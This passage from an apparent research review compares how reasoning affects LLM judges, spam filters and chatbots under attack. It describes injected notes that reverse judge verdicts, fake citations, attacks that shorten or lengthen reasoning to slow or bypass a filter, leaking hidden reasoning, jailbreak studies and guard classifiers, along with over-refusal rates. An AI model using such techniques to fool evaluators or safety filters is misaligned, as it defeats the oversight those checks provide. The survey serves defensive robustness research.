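Extra reasoning has less room to help recent models resist commands. Plain commands and excuses got at most 6% of flagged requests past the 2026 LLM judges that Li and colleagues tested, so any improvement there would be hard to see.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning as a judge that had to pick the better of two responses. The attack added a note to the worse response, telling the evaluator that someone had checked the response and found it correct. The operator instructed every judge to ignore claims about grading. The table compares these judges with one small model and three decision models. Its last column gives accuracy without the note on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs where one response is correct.

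| Judge | Writes reasoning? | Correct verdicts reversed by the note | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | 1.1% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | No | 2.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No | 77.3% | 65.6% |
| DReX-Max (decision model) | No | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | No | 23.3% | 82.3% |
| Mercury-Decide (decision model) | No | 49.0% | 79.7% |

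The two GPT-5.6 rows differ by about three verdicts out of some 260, too few to attribute to reasoning. The decision models are more informative. DReX-Max writes nothing and the note never fooled it, so a model can resist this kind of text without written reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B would be a better model to test with and without reasoning, because the note fooled it most of the time.

Reasoning made GPT-5.6 more accurate and more consistent. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 9.7% of its JudgeBench verdicts without reasoning, compared with 1.4–2.6% for the two reasoning judges. But the accuracy seems to come mostly from solving the problem, and a spam judge has no equivalent answer to work out. When GPT-5.6 wrote a reference answer in advance, 11 of 14 decision models reached 90.3–93.4% accuracy on the same JudgeBench questions without doing any reasoning themselves.

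Reasoning also gave no clear protection against made-up evidence. Adding fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that generates text, Opus 5.5 with reasoning included. A model can reason at length about a citation without finding out whether the source exists. (One type of fake citation, an invented quotation, usually changed the content of the response too, so Subramanian treats the results for that type as unreliable.)

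Small judges gain more. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared three small Qwen 3 models with their reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning added about 10 percentage points of accuracy to the largest, which has 4 billion parameters, and roughly doubled its computation. They also measured how often its verdict survived various irrelevant additions:

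| Change to the input | Verdict unchanged, no reasoning | Verdict unchanged, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| A famous name attached to one answer | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| A random remark about one of the assistants | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| A longer version of the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning improved the judge's resistance to the claim about popular opinion, which resembles an attack, by 5.2 points. It improved resistance to the random remark, which described volunteer work at an animal shelter, by almost as much, 4.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore looks like a general resistance to added text, which a more accurate judge would probably have anyway. None of these additions changes in response to the judge's answers, as a real attacker's would.

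Safety questions were an exception to the accuracy result. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7%, but a detailed rubric without reasoning raised it to 95.3%. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety labels follow from a policy, so spelling out the policy helps more than having the model reason about it. Many filters apply such a policy, so their operators could try a more detailed rubric before adding longer reasoning.

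### Misleading reasoning from a doctor

Nobody seems to have varied how much a model reasons when it faces the Criteria Attack or Wang and colleagues' comments. The closest experiment is medical. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, asked models for a list of possible diagnoses in 61 difficult published cases, then repeated the request with notes from a fictional doctor who had missed the correct diagnosis. The prompt told the model to do its own analysis. The notes gave no instructions and looked like honest professional reasoning.

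Across 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the misleading notes lowered the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with no reasoning and 1.7–4.4 points at its higher settings. The Qwen3 model lost 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, with no consistent trend as its reasoning budget grew, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either setting.

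This is some evidence that reasoning can protect against bad arguments as well as commands, at least in models that are vulnerable without it. It applies less directly to spam filters, because a diagnostic model can still find a missed diagnosis in the case notes on its own and may list several diagnoses, whereas a classifier must choose one label. Lopez and colleagues also found that even otherwise resilient models remained vulnerable when the doctor kept arguing over several turns.

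An operator can also use compute for several separate runs instead of one long one. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times. Of the fictional doctor's suggestions that experts rated as potentially fatal, the models repeated 32.1% on average, but only 5.3% appeared in more than half of a model's runs. Keeping only suggestions that appear in most runs would therefore remove most of the potentially fatal ones, but also any good suggestion that a model made only occasionally.

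For a classifier, the equivalent is a majority vote, which protects against attacks that usually fail but makes attacks that usually succeed more reliable. If an attack gets an email through in 30% of independent runs, a vote of five runs lets it through 16% of the time. If the attack works in 70% of runs, the vote lets it through 84% of the time.

### Attacks on the length of the reasoning

If long reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to shorten it. Human testers at OpenAI found a prompt that makes a model reason less, and Zaremba and colleagues combined it with 64 examples of the wrong answer. This "Think Less" attack succeeded more often than the examples alone, especially on o1-mini, whose reasoning shrank the most. o1-preview was much more resistant. Operators can spot the attack fairly easily by flagging inputs that get unusually little reasoning.

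Very long reasoning can also be a sign that an attack has succeeded. At all but the lowest compute setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops, and they warn that attackers might cause this on purpose, which they call "nerd sniping". However, a confusing input could make a model both reason for longer and answer wrongly, even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

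An attack that deliberately lengthens reasoning supports this second reading. Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, added ten tokens to maths questions. Using the model's internal gradients, they chose tokens that make a long sample answer more likely, encourage words such as "Wait", and discourage the markers that end the reasoning and the answer. They ran the attack on two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 50 questions from each of two sets. These are the results on one set:

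| Model | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, 8 billion parameters | 574 → 1,914 | 70% → 92% | 22 → 55 seconds |
| Qwen-based, 7 billion parameters | 169 → 1,531 | 82% → 88% | 12 → 42 seconds |

The attack made the models slower and more expensive to run but, if anything, more accurate. The same text also lengthened the reasoning of larger models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. A spam filter attacked this way could develop a backlog and cost more to run while still labeling every message correctly. But if the operator delivers mail unchecked whenever the filter takes too long, a spammer can get spam through just by slowing the filter down.

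### Reasoning that outsiders can read

Wu and colleagues also found that more reasoning can make a model look much worse when they checked its reasoning, rather than its final answer, for malicious text, such as an injected instruction or a secret the model was supposed to keep. In the injection test, the share of R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning that was free of such text fell from about 90% with a budget of 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000.

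They explain the drop with a short calculation. Suppose that, whatever the model has written so far, the next token has at least a probability $p$ of being malicious. The probability that at least one malicious token appears within $L$ tokens is then at least

$$1 - (1 - p)^L.$$

With $p$ = 0.0001, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The assumption that the risk never falls below $p$ is strong, because a model may not mention an instruction again after its reasoning has rejected it. But even without that assumption, longer reasoning can't do better by this measure, because adding text doesn't remove what is already there.

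This matters a great deal if the attacker wants to extract a secret and can read the reasoning, but it matters little for a classifier's label. A spam filter may fail this test by quoting an injected command and explaining why it will ignore the command, and still answer SPAM. Wu and colleagues make the same point about injected commands in general, since the attacker usually cares only about the final output. When they judged the same 12 models by final answers, longer reasoning generally helped against injections.

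Visible reasoning still carries some risk for a classifier. A spammer who can read it learns which criteria the filter applied to a message, whereas the Criteria Attack has to guess them. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully remove this risk. In a public competition, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Tools are a second risk, because some reasoning models can use them before they answer. A filter might look up a sender or open a link, and a harmful action at that stage does damage even if the final label is correct. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside services while reasoning. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning avoided an unsafe call fell from 100% to about 87%.

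### Training first, reasoning second

Images were the exception in OpenAI's experiments. A set of 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot also fooled a version of o1 46% of the time. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the pictures still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of compute shown.

According to the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), a model has to understand an attacked input reasonably well before reasoning about it can help. Extra compute should therefore do more for a model whose training included material similar to the attack. The acronym reflects the prediction that models that are already robust gain the most.

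To test whether reasoning makes a classifier harder to fool, researchers asked five models to classify the same 200 pictures with and without written reasoning. Two of the models had undergone adversarial training, which uses examples altered to fool a model.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy on altered pictures | Gain from reasoning, altered | Gain from reasoning, originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
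| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% → 44.5% | 6.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 13.0% → 18.0% | 5.0 points | 10.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 27.0% → 27.5% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% → 65.5% | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% → 73.0% | 11.0 points | 10.5 points |

Reasoning helped the two trained models as much on altered pictures as on the originals, while the other three lost about half the benefit or more. The individual differences are small, however. LLaVA's 6.5-point gain amounts to 13 pictures and FARE's 9.5-point gain to 19, so McDonald and colleagues can't rule out chance as the reason the gains differ by showing that only one is statistically significant.

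A stronger attack, which used the models' internals, gave a clearer contrast. The prompt told the model to trust a written description over the picture if the two conflicted, and the researchers repeated the description to add compute. Five repetitions raised the average number of steps needed to fool Delta2 from 25 to 63, but only from 6 to 7 for LLaVA. However, the repetition only lengthened the prompt, and no model wrote any extra reasoning.

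If the hypothesis also holds for text, extra reasoning should help most against the attacks that developers train against, which are mainly injected commands. It should help less against false rules and plausible arguments, which look like ordinary content. This would fit the results on text so far, but the experiments on the hypothesis itself used only models that read images. Testing it on text would require training a text classifier on false rules and then varying how long it reasons.

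### Reasoning that isn't written down

Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning in continuous vectors, lists of numbers that the model passes forward without turning them into words. This latent reasoning takes much less computation, since around ten vectors can replace hundreds of written tokens. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested whether it is as robust as written reasoning.

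One attack adds five tokens to the start of a maths question, chosen with the help of the model's internals to make a wrong answer more likely. On a set of primary-school problems, it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, which writes its reasoning, from 40.7% to 25.3%. CODI, a latent model built from the same Llama, fell from 56.0% to 3.9%, and the four other latent models ended below 5%. A small DeepSeek model that writes its reasoning fell from 77.3% to 61.4%.

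Part of this gap may reflect the attack rather than the models. An attacker can quite easily follow gradients through a few continuous vectors, but written reasoning involves choosing one word at a time, which makes the search harder. But the latent models were also generally less robust to irrelevant sentences containing numbers, a test that needs no access to a model's internals. Training a latent model may also make it more specialised and so more fragile, whichever way it reasons.

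In models that also read images, replacing the latent vectors with zeros had almost no effect on accuracy, so latent reasoning probably didn't make those models harder or easier to fool.

This result comes from small models solving maths and visual puzzles, so it may not hold for every classifier that writes no reasoning, such as DReX-Max.

### More accurate, but overconfident

An attacker also benefits from a filter's ordinary mistakes, which depend on where the operator sets the cutoff. A mail provider can't block much legitimate mail, so it may accept a false positive rate of only 1%, meaning the filter wrongly flags at most one harmless message in a hundred. The useful measure is then recall at that rate, the share of harmful messages the filter still catches.

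Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning’s Razor*, measured this for models that detect unsafe text and models that detect hallucinations, which are answers that the source material doesn't support. They ran each model with and without reasoning, and took its confidence from the probability of the label token. These are the averages for three models with specialised training:

| Model and task | Accuracy, no reasoning → reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, no reasoning → reasoning |
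|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unsafe text | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucinations | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% |
| Lynx-70B, hallucinations | 76.4% → 86.5% | 55.9% → 52.7% |

Reasoning made every model more accurate at its default cutoff but worse at the strict one. At the strict cutoff, the first model would catch about 400 of 1,000 unsafe messages without reasoning and 138 with it. The general-purpose models in the study mostly showed the same pattern.

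The cause is the model's confidence. Without reasoning, many scores fall in the middle of the range, and mistakes tend to fall there too. With reasoning, nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, including those for wrong answers, so raising the cutoff no longer separates mistakes from correct detections. In one example, the model initially assigns a 9% probability of being unsafe to a harmless request for a video script about earning money with AI tools. The probability rises to 99% as the model writes about scams and vulnerable people.

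Chegini and colleagues also show that the average probability rises during reasoning across many harmless inputs that the model ended up flagging. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the average includes only flagged inputs, which had to finish with a high probability. The comparison of all the scores with and without reasoning is more convincing.

The scores may be extreme because each one is the probability of a label given a single piece of reasoning, and another run might have produced different reasoning. In the made-up spam example with two possible lines of reasoning, the overall probability of SPAM was 0.89, but a single run would give either 0.98 or 0.10. If this is the main cause, averaging the scores from several runs should restore much of the lost detail.

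Chegini and colleagues tried a remedy that needs less compute, averaging a score produced with reasoning and one produced without it. In hallucination detection, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives was 51.8% without reasoning, 39.2% with it, and 58.0% with the averaged score, which also had the highest accuracy. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked badly. On unsafe text, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave a recall of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and recall was zero for several datasets.

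Reasoning didn't always lower recall. On questions about Covid research, it raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model already made very few false alarms there. Operators therefore have to measure the trade-off on their own data, at the cutoff they intend to use.

None of these inputs came from an attacker, but the extreme scores would probably help one. If an attack changes a reasoning classifier's conclusion, the classifier is likely to give the message a score close to certainty, so an operator who has people check only the uncertain cases would miss it.

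## Classification robustness and the safety of open-ended generation

A scammer might ask a chatbot to write a phishing email and then try to get that email past a spam filter. The filter fails if it mislabels the email. The chatbot's task is open-ended generation, in which a model can write anything, and it fails if it produces harmful content. A result about one task may not apply to the other, even though attackers use injected commands, invented context and persuasion on both.

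### Four points of comparison

| | Labelling an email | Answering a request |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | A wrong label | Harmful content, to some degree |
| Who decides | The correct label | A disputed policy and a grader |
| Inputs open to attack | Any email | Only requests for something harmful |
| What the attacker gains | One wrong decision | Text or information to use elsewhere |

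Early research on adversarial attacks mostly dealt with classifiers, where success was easy to define. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that "harmful" has no comparable definition, and that even people struggle to judge whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Researchers therefore usually ask another language model to grade a chatbot's replies. Many such graders count anything other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the reply is harmless. A defence that filters replies can score well just because its filter resembles the grader and misses the same things. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) compared six graders with the majority vote of three experts and found that a simple rule-based grader agreed with the experts only 56% of the time.

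Some classifiers also lack an agreed standard for correct answers. A moderation filter applies a disputed policy, and Wang and colleagues' film reviews showed that even a rating task can lack a definite answer. Whether a task has a clear standard, as arithmetic does, or a disputed one, as moderation does, may matter more than whether it involves classification or open-ended generation.

An attack on a classifier has to leave the correct label unchanged, which is why researchers argue about whether added text contains new facts. Rando and colleagues note that jailbreaks don't have this limit, because a chatbot should never produce harmful content, whatever the input. In practice, the input matters again when someone has to grade the reply, because an attacker who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the chatbot to repeat it has learned nothing.

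An attacker's gain from a jailbreak also depends on how well the model works afterward. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models and measured the jailbroken models' scores on five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. A confused chatbot is little use to an attacker who needs expert help, so this loss offers some protection, but less as models improve. It doesn't protect a spam filter in the same way, because a spammer only needs the model to answer HAM, even if its reasoning is incoherent.

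### Longer reasoning and harmful requests

The extra reasoning that helped o1-preview and o1-mini resist injected commands had mixed effects on harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues first combined 60 requests that broke OpenAI's policies with 35 known jailbreaks. The replies became safer almost steadily as the models used more compute, even when the researchers scored only the worst tenth of the replies to each request.

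They then let the attacking model from their maths experiments reword the requests freely. At every level of compute, it succeeded within a few attempts, so more reasoning gave little or no protection.

Forty human testers tried to get o1-preview to break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, without knowing how much compute it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest compute level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average covers only about 20 successful prompts, so the doubling is approximate. When the researchers tried the successful prompts from each level at the other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

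Wu and colleagues found that letting open models reason for longer barely changed how often they refused unsafe requests. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests in 45 categories, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% whether it could reason for 100 tokens or 16,000. In the same study, longer reasoning raised QwQ-32B's rate of protecting a secret in its prompt from about 60% to 80%. The SORRY-Bench requests were direct, and nobody revised them after a refusal, so the flat result is better evidence about ordinary refusals than about resistance to a determined attacker.

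### Ambiguity and its rivals

Both teams suggest that ambiguous policies limit how much reasoning can help. In one of OpenAI's examples, the request is about how people in earlier years plagiarised academic work without getting caught. The model describes copying and paraphrasing in general terms and adds that modern software makes both harder. The grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, though Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in the reply.

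The best evidence for the ambiguity explanation comes from the OpenAI study itself. When the rule under attack was unambiguous, giving the model more compute did help, even though the attacker had the same freedom to rewrite the request. The researchers compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law. More time may help a judge apply the law, but it can't resolve the law's ambiguities.

For the rewritten requests, however, Zaremba and colleagues mainly blame a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy. The grader compared each reply with the original harmful request, but the model had seen only the rewritten one. A model could therefore follow its policy perfectly and still fail the test, and in that case more reasoning wouldn't help. The results with human testers give this explanation some support, because expert human judges evaluated those attacks and more compute did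 seem to help. But people also attack differently from a program, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grader's effect, which could be done by having the same experts grade the program's successful attacks.

The same information can also serve good and bad purposes. One original request asked how to conceal a dangerous plan from people who might intervene. The rewritten version asked for an educational comparison of online privacy tools. The answer could still help the person with the plan, so the grader wasn't simply wrong. But nothing in the new message revealed the danger, so more reasoning about the message couldn't have found it.

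These explanations call for different remedies. An operator can clarify an ambiguous policy, and a researcher can replace a poor grader. But if harmless and dangerous users ask for the same information in the same words, the operator has to learn more about the user or accept some misuse.

Reasoning seems to help when the user's aim is hard to work out. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on harmful requests that they could understand only by combining pieces of a long text. The models were very safe when the request was explicit and much less safe when they had to piece it together. The aim was the same in both versions, so ambiguity in the policy can't explain the drop in safety. Difficulty in combining the pieces can't fully explain it either, because the models could often reconstruct harmless aims split up in a similar way. Higher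 reasoning effort made the models refuse more often, but they still gave some unsafe answers.

### Refusing too much

A chatbot can avoid every jailbreak by refusing every request. Refusal rates on harmful requests therefore need a second number beside them, just as a spam filter's detection rate needs its rate of false alarms. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) combines the two:

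$$\text{Cal} = R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{over}}$$

$R_{\text{harm}}$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $R_{\text{over}}$ is the share of harmless ones. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0. The study tested 18 models, including five pairs of a reasoning model and a related model without visible reasoning:

| Reasoning model / other model | Cal, reasoning | Cal, other | Difference |
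|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 0.71 | 0.54 | +0.17 |
| QwQ / Qwen 2.5 | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 0.43 | 0.65 | −0.22 |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | −0.36 |

OpenAI's o4-mini looked like one of the safest models because it refused 96% of the harmful requests, but it also refused 49% of the harmless ones, which had been chosen to sound sensitive. GPT-4.1 Mini refused 90% of the harmful requests and far fewer of the harmless ones. Most of the pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models also differ in other ways. The Qwen3 pair is the cleanest comparison because both versions share a base model. In that pair, reasoning made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones.

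The same paper argues that training matters more than the amount of deliberation. DeepSeek R1 was trained partly with reinforcement learning, and the paper suggests that the important part was a reward for harmless responses, which covered the reasoning as well as the answer. A smaller model trained only to imitate R1's reasoning refused 65% of harmful requests, while R1 refused 85%. Both refused 8% of harmless ones. But R1 is about 20 times as large, which could explain some of the gap. Reinforcement learning alone can't be sufficient, since o4-mini and Qwen3 were probably trained with it too.

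Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the effect of training more directly. They fine-tuned four open reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, plus 100 harmless examples, and varied the reasoning in those responses. They then attacked the models with PAIR, in which a second model keeps revising a harmful request in light of the replies. These are averages over the four models:

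| Reasoning in the training examples | PAIR success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 76% | 2.0% |
| Copied from DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 1.9% |
| From DeepSeek-R1, with instructions to refuse firmly | 13% | 7.5% |
| Short reasoning from GPT-4o | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| A checklist of eight harm categories | 7% | 9.4% |
| None, only a refusal | 38.5% | 4.8% |

The short reasoning and the checklist protected the models about as well as the long reasoning. One harmful pattern in the copied reasoning was what the researchers call weak vacillation, in which the model correctly rejects the harmful request but wavers over some innocent-looking part of the framing, such as a character it has been asked to play. In a test on one model, removing every other risky pattern didn't help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the average attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

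The checklist's success is consistent with Jayarao and colleagues' finding that a detailed rubric helped a small judge model on safety questions more than reasoning did. However, Zhang and colleagues tested each of their models on only 50 harmful questions, and the 38.5% figure for training without reasoning covers results ranging from 2% to 64%.

### A decision made early

Longer reasoning can't change many refusals if the outcome is nearly fixed before the reasoning begins. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict whether four open reasoning models would refuse a request, using only the internal state at the first token of the reasoning. Given one request that a reasoning model refused and one that it answered, the predictor rated the refused request as the likelier refusal 84–95% of the time. The first word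 alone predicted refusals much less accurately.

The researchers also cut the reasoning off after its first 20% and generated eight answers from that point. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The reasoning often appeared to change direction later, but about 74% of these apparent changes came when the outcome was already almost certain.

Ri and colleagues acknowledge that a model can decide early and still decide well, because many requests are easy to judge. Their comparison of the models with reasoning on and off is more troubling. Reasoning left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of requests. For the rest, it made three models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. The effect was roughly like moving a spam filter's cutoff, which trades one kind of error for the other without making the filter better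 at telling spam from legitimate mail.

Average success rates can hide large differences between attacks. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from three families on 35 tests. Attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the others. But an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded 63% of the time on the reasoning models and 31% on the others, while attempts to obtain malicious web scripts succeeded 4% of the time on the reasoning models and 33% on the others. The automated search result comes from a single test and doesn't hold for every family. DeepSeek's reasoning model was far more vulnerable to the search than its non-reasoning counterpart (81.5% versus 3.7%), but the Llama-based reasoning model was less vulnerable than its counterpart.

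*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* cites an experiment in which attacks on a model's safety reasoning cut its refusal rate from 98% to below 2%. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?* that reasoning can both reduce and increase the harm from jailbreaks.

### Recent models and disagreeing judges

The grader remains a problem in tests of recent models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using one method that searches for a working prompt and one that rewrites the request persuasively in a single step. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed every apparent success. The share of attempts that count as jailbreaks depends on how many judges have to agree:

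| Judges who call the reply harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four (Franco's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap ranks depending on the rule. Across the study, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed as harmful 66.5% of the replies it reviewed, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0% of the same replies. Researchers don't face this kind of disagreement when they count how many phishing emails got through a filter.

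Fable 5 also returned a reply to only 56% of the attacks, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the attacks that got a reply, the search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 (10.1% and 9.7%). Much of Fable 5's advantage against the search therefore comes from not answering. Franco didn't test harmless requests, so the results can't show whether Fable 5 recognises harm better or just declines more.

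The models differed much more clearly in their resistance to persuasion. Among attacks that got a reply, persuasion succeeded 0.7% of the time against Fable 5, 3.1% against Opus 4.8 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three, so newer models aren't always safer. But Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a different and possibly stronger model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### The case for one problem

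*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes jailbreaks and injected commands as instances of the same adversarial problem that researchers studied for a decade in other machine-learning systems. A good argument for this view is that a chatbot must decide whether to refuse a request before answering it, which is a classification task with two labels. The attacker searches for an input that makes the chatbot misclassify a request.

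In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) directly compared classification robustness with the safety of open-ended generation, though on models from 2023 and 2024. They trained models of many sizes on six classification tasks, including spam detection, and tested chatbots from one model family on harmful requests. None of the classifiers wrote any reasoning. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of each input.

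They describe the chatbots' behaviour as similar to the classifiers', but the results on model size differ. Larger chatbots were steadily harder to attack, while larger classifiers were harder to attack only on some tasks. One spam classifier was easier to fool than another with a fiftieth of its parameters.

Howe and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which the chatbots had received and the classifiers hadn't. When they trained the classifiers on attacked examples, attack success rates on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and larger models needed fewer rounds. If they are right, the difference would disappear if both kinds of model had the same training. One generation task and one family of chatbots are too little evidence to confirm this.

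### When a classifier guards a chatbot

Many operators place a classifier in front of a chatbot, as TypeSafe's recommended screening questions do. A labelling error can then become a safety failure. If a second classifier checks the replies, harmful content reaches the user only if the first one passes the request, the chatbot gives a harmful reply and the second passes that reply:

$$p(\text{harm}) = p(\text{request passes}) \times p(\text{harmful reply} \mid \text{request passes}) \times p(\text{reply passes} \mid \text{harmful reply})$$

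In a made-up example, a disguise has a 20% chance of fooling the first classifier, a 30% chance of fooling the chatbot and a 10% chance of fooling the second classifier. If these failures are independent, the overall risk is 0.6%. But they may have a common cause. If a disguise that fools the first classifier also tends to fool the chatbot and the second classifier, the last two chances might rise to 80% and 50%, and the overall risk to 8%, which testing each part separately would not reveal.

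In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, built at Anthropic to keep its chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained one classifier on requests and another on replies. The reply classifier updates its estimate after every token, so it can stop a harmful reply partway through.

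The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. A beginner who wanted to make a weapon would need many detailed and reliable answers, so a single mistake by the classifier would help them little. A universal jailbreak might get ten answers in only ten attempts. If each attempt instead had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, ten answers would take about 200 attempts, and the operator would have plenty of time to notice.

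Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak of a model guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. A later version refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The version that people attacked used more compute and refused far more harmless requests, so its resistance to human attackers doesn't necessarily carry over to the later version.

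Even when the reply classifier correctly flagged an answer, an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through. This error briefly made it appear that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

A reply can also look harmless when it is classified without the rest of the conversation. The successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), therefore evaluates each reply together with the exchange that led to it. To save money, it runs its expensive classifier only on exchanges that a cheaper check has flagged. It also uses probes of the model's internal activity. However, Zhu and colleagues report that the strongest known attack on deployed classifiers evades them almost every time, with almost no loss in the quality of the chatbot's answers.

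*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), which tried to stop chatbots from helping with one forbidden subject, argues that preventing injected commands would also prevent jailbreaks, and vice versa. Willison treats the two as separate problems. For a guard classifier, they are largely the same, since an injected command that makes it answer "safe" lets the harmful request through. But a guard that ignores every injected command can still let through a request with a plausible excuse, or one whose answer the policy doesn't clearly forbid.

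### Whether one score predicts the other

No study seems to have tested the same models under the same attacks both as classifiers and as chatbots, so a good score in one role is weak evidence about the other. Resistance to injected commands probably carries over best, because a model can apply the same training in both roles. Resistance to persuasion and to ambiguous requests is harder to predict. Improving resistance to one kind of attack also doesn't necessarily improve resistance to another. In OpenAI's experiments, a change that protected two models against injected commands did little to stop rewritten harmful requests.

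A suitable study would give a few dozen models the same requests in two roles. Each model would act as a classifier, deciding whether a written policy forbids a request, and as a chatbot, answering the request under the same policy. Half of the requests would clearly fall under the policy and half would be open to dispute, and each would appear with and without an attack. Experts who know the policy would grade the replies. The study would also include harmless requests to identify models that refuse too often. Adding a task unrelated to safety, such as spam detection, would test whether any link between robust classification and safe generation extends beyond recognising harmful requests.

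Average scores across models wouldn't be enough to show whether robust classification predicts safe generation. With only 18 models, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.78, and more capable models might do better on both tests for unrelated reasons. The researchers should also check, request by request, whether a model that mislabels an attacked request goes on to answer it. If models often label a request as forbidden and then answer it anyway, a classification test will miss many of the failures that matter in a chatbot. Testing each model as a classifier and as a chatbot at several levels of reasoning effort would show whether ambiguity limits the benefit of longer reasoning in each role. If longer reasoning helped in both roles on clear requests but not on disputed ones, the clarity of the policy would matter more than whether the model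 returns a label or an answer.

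## Defences that read the attacker's text and defences that check its source

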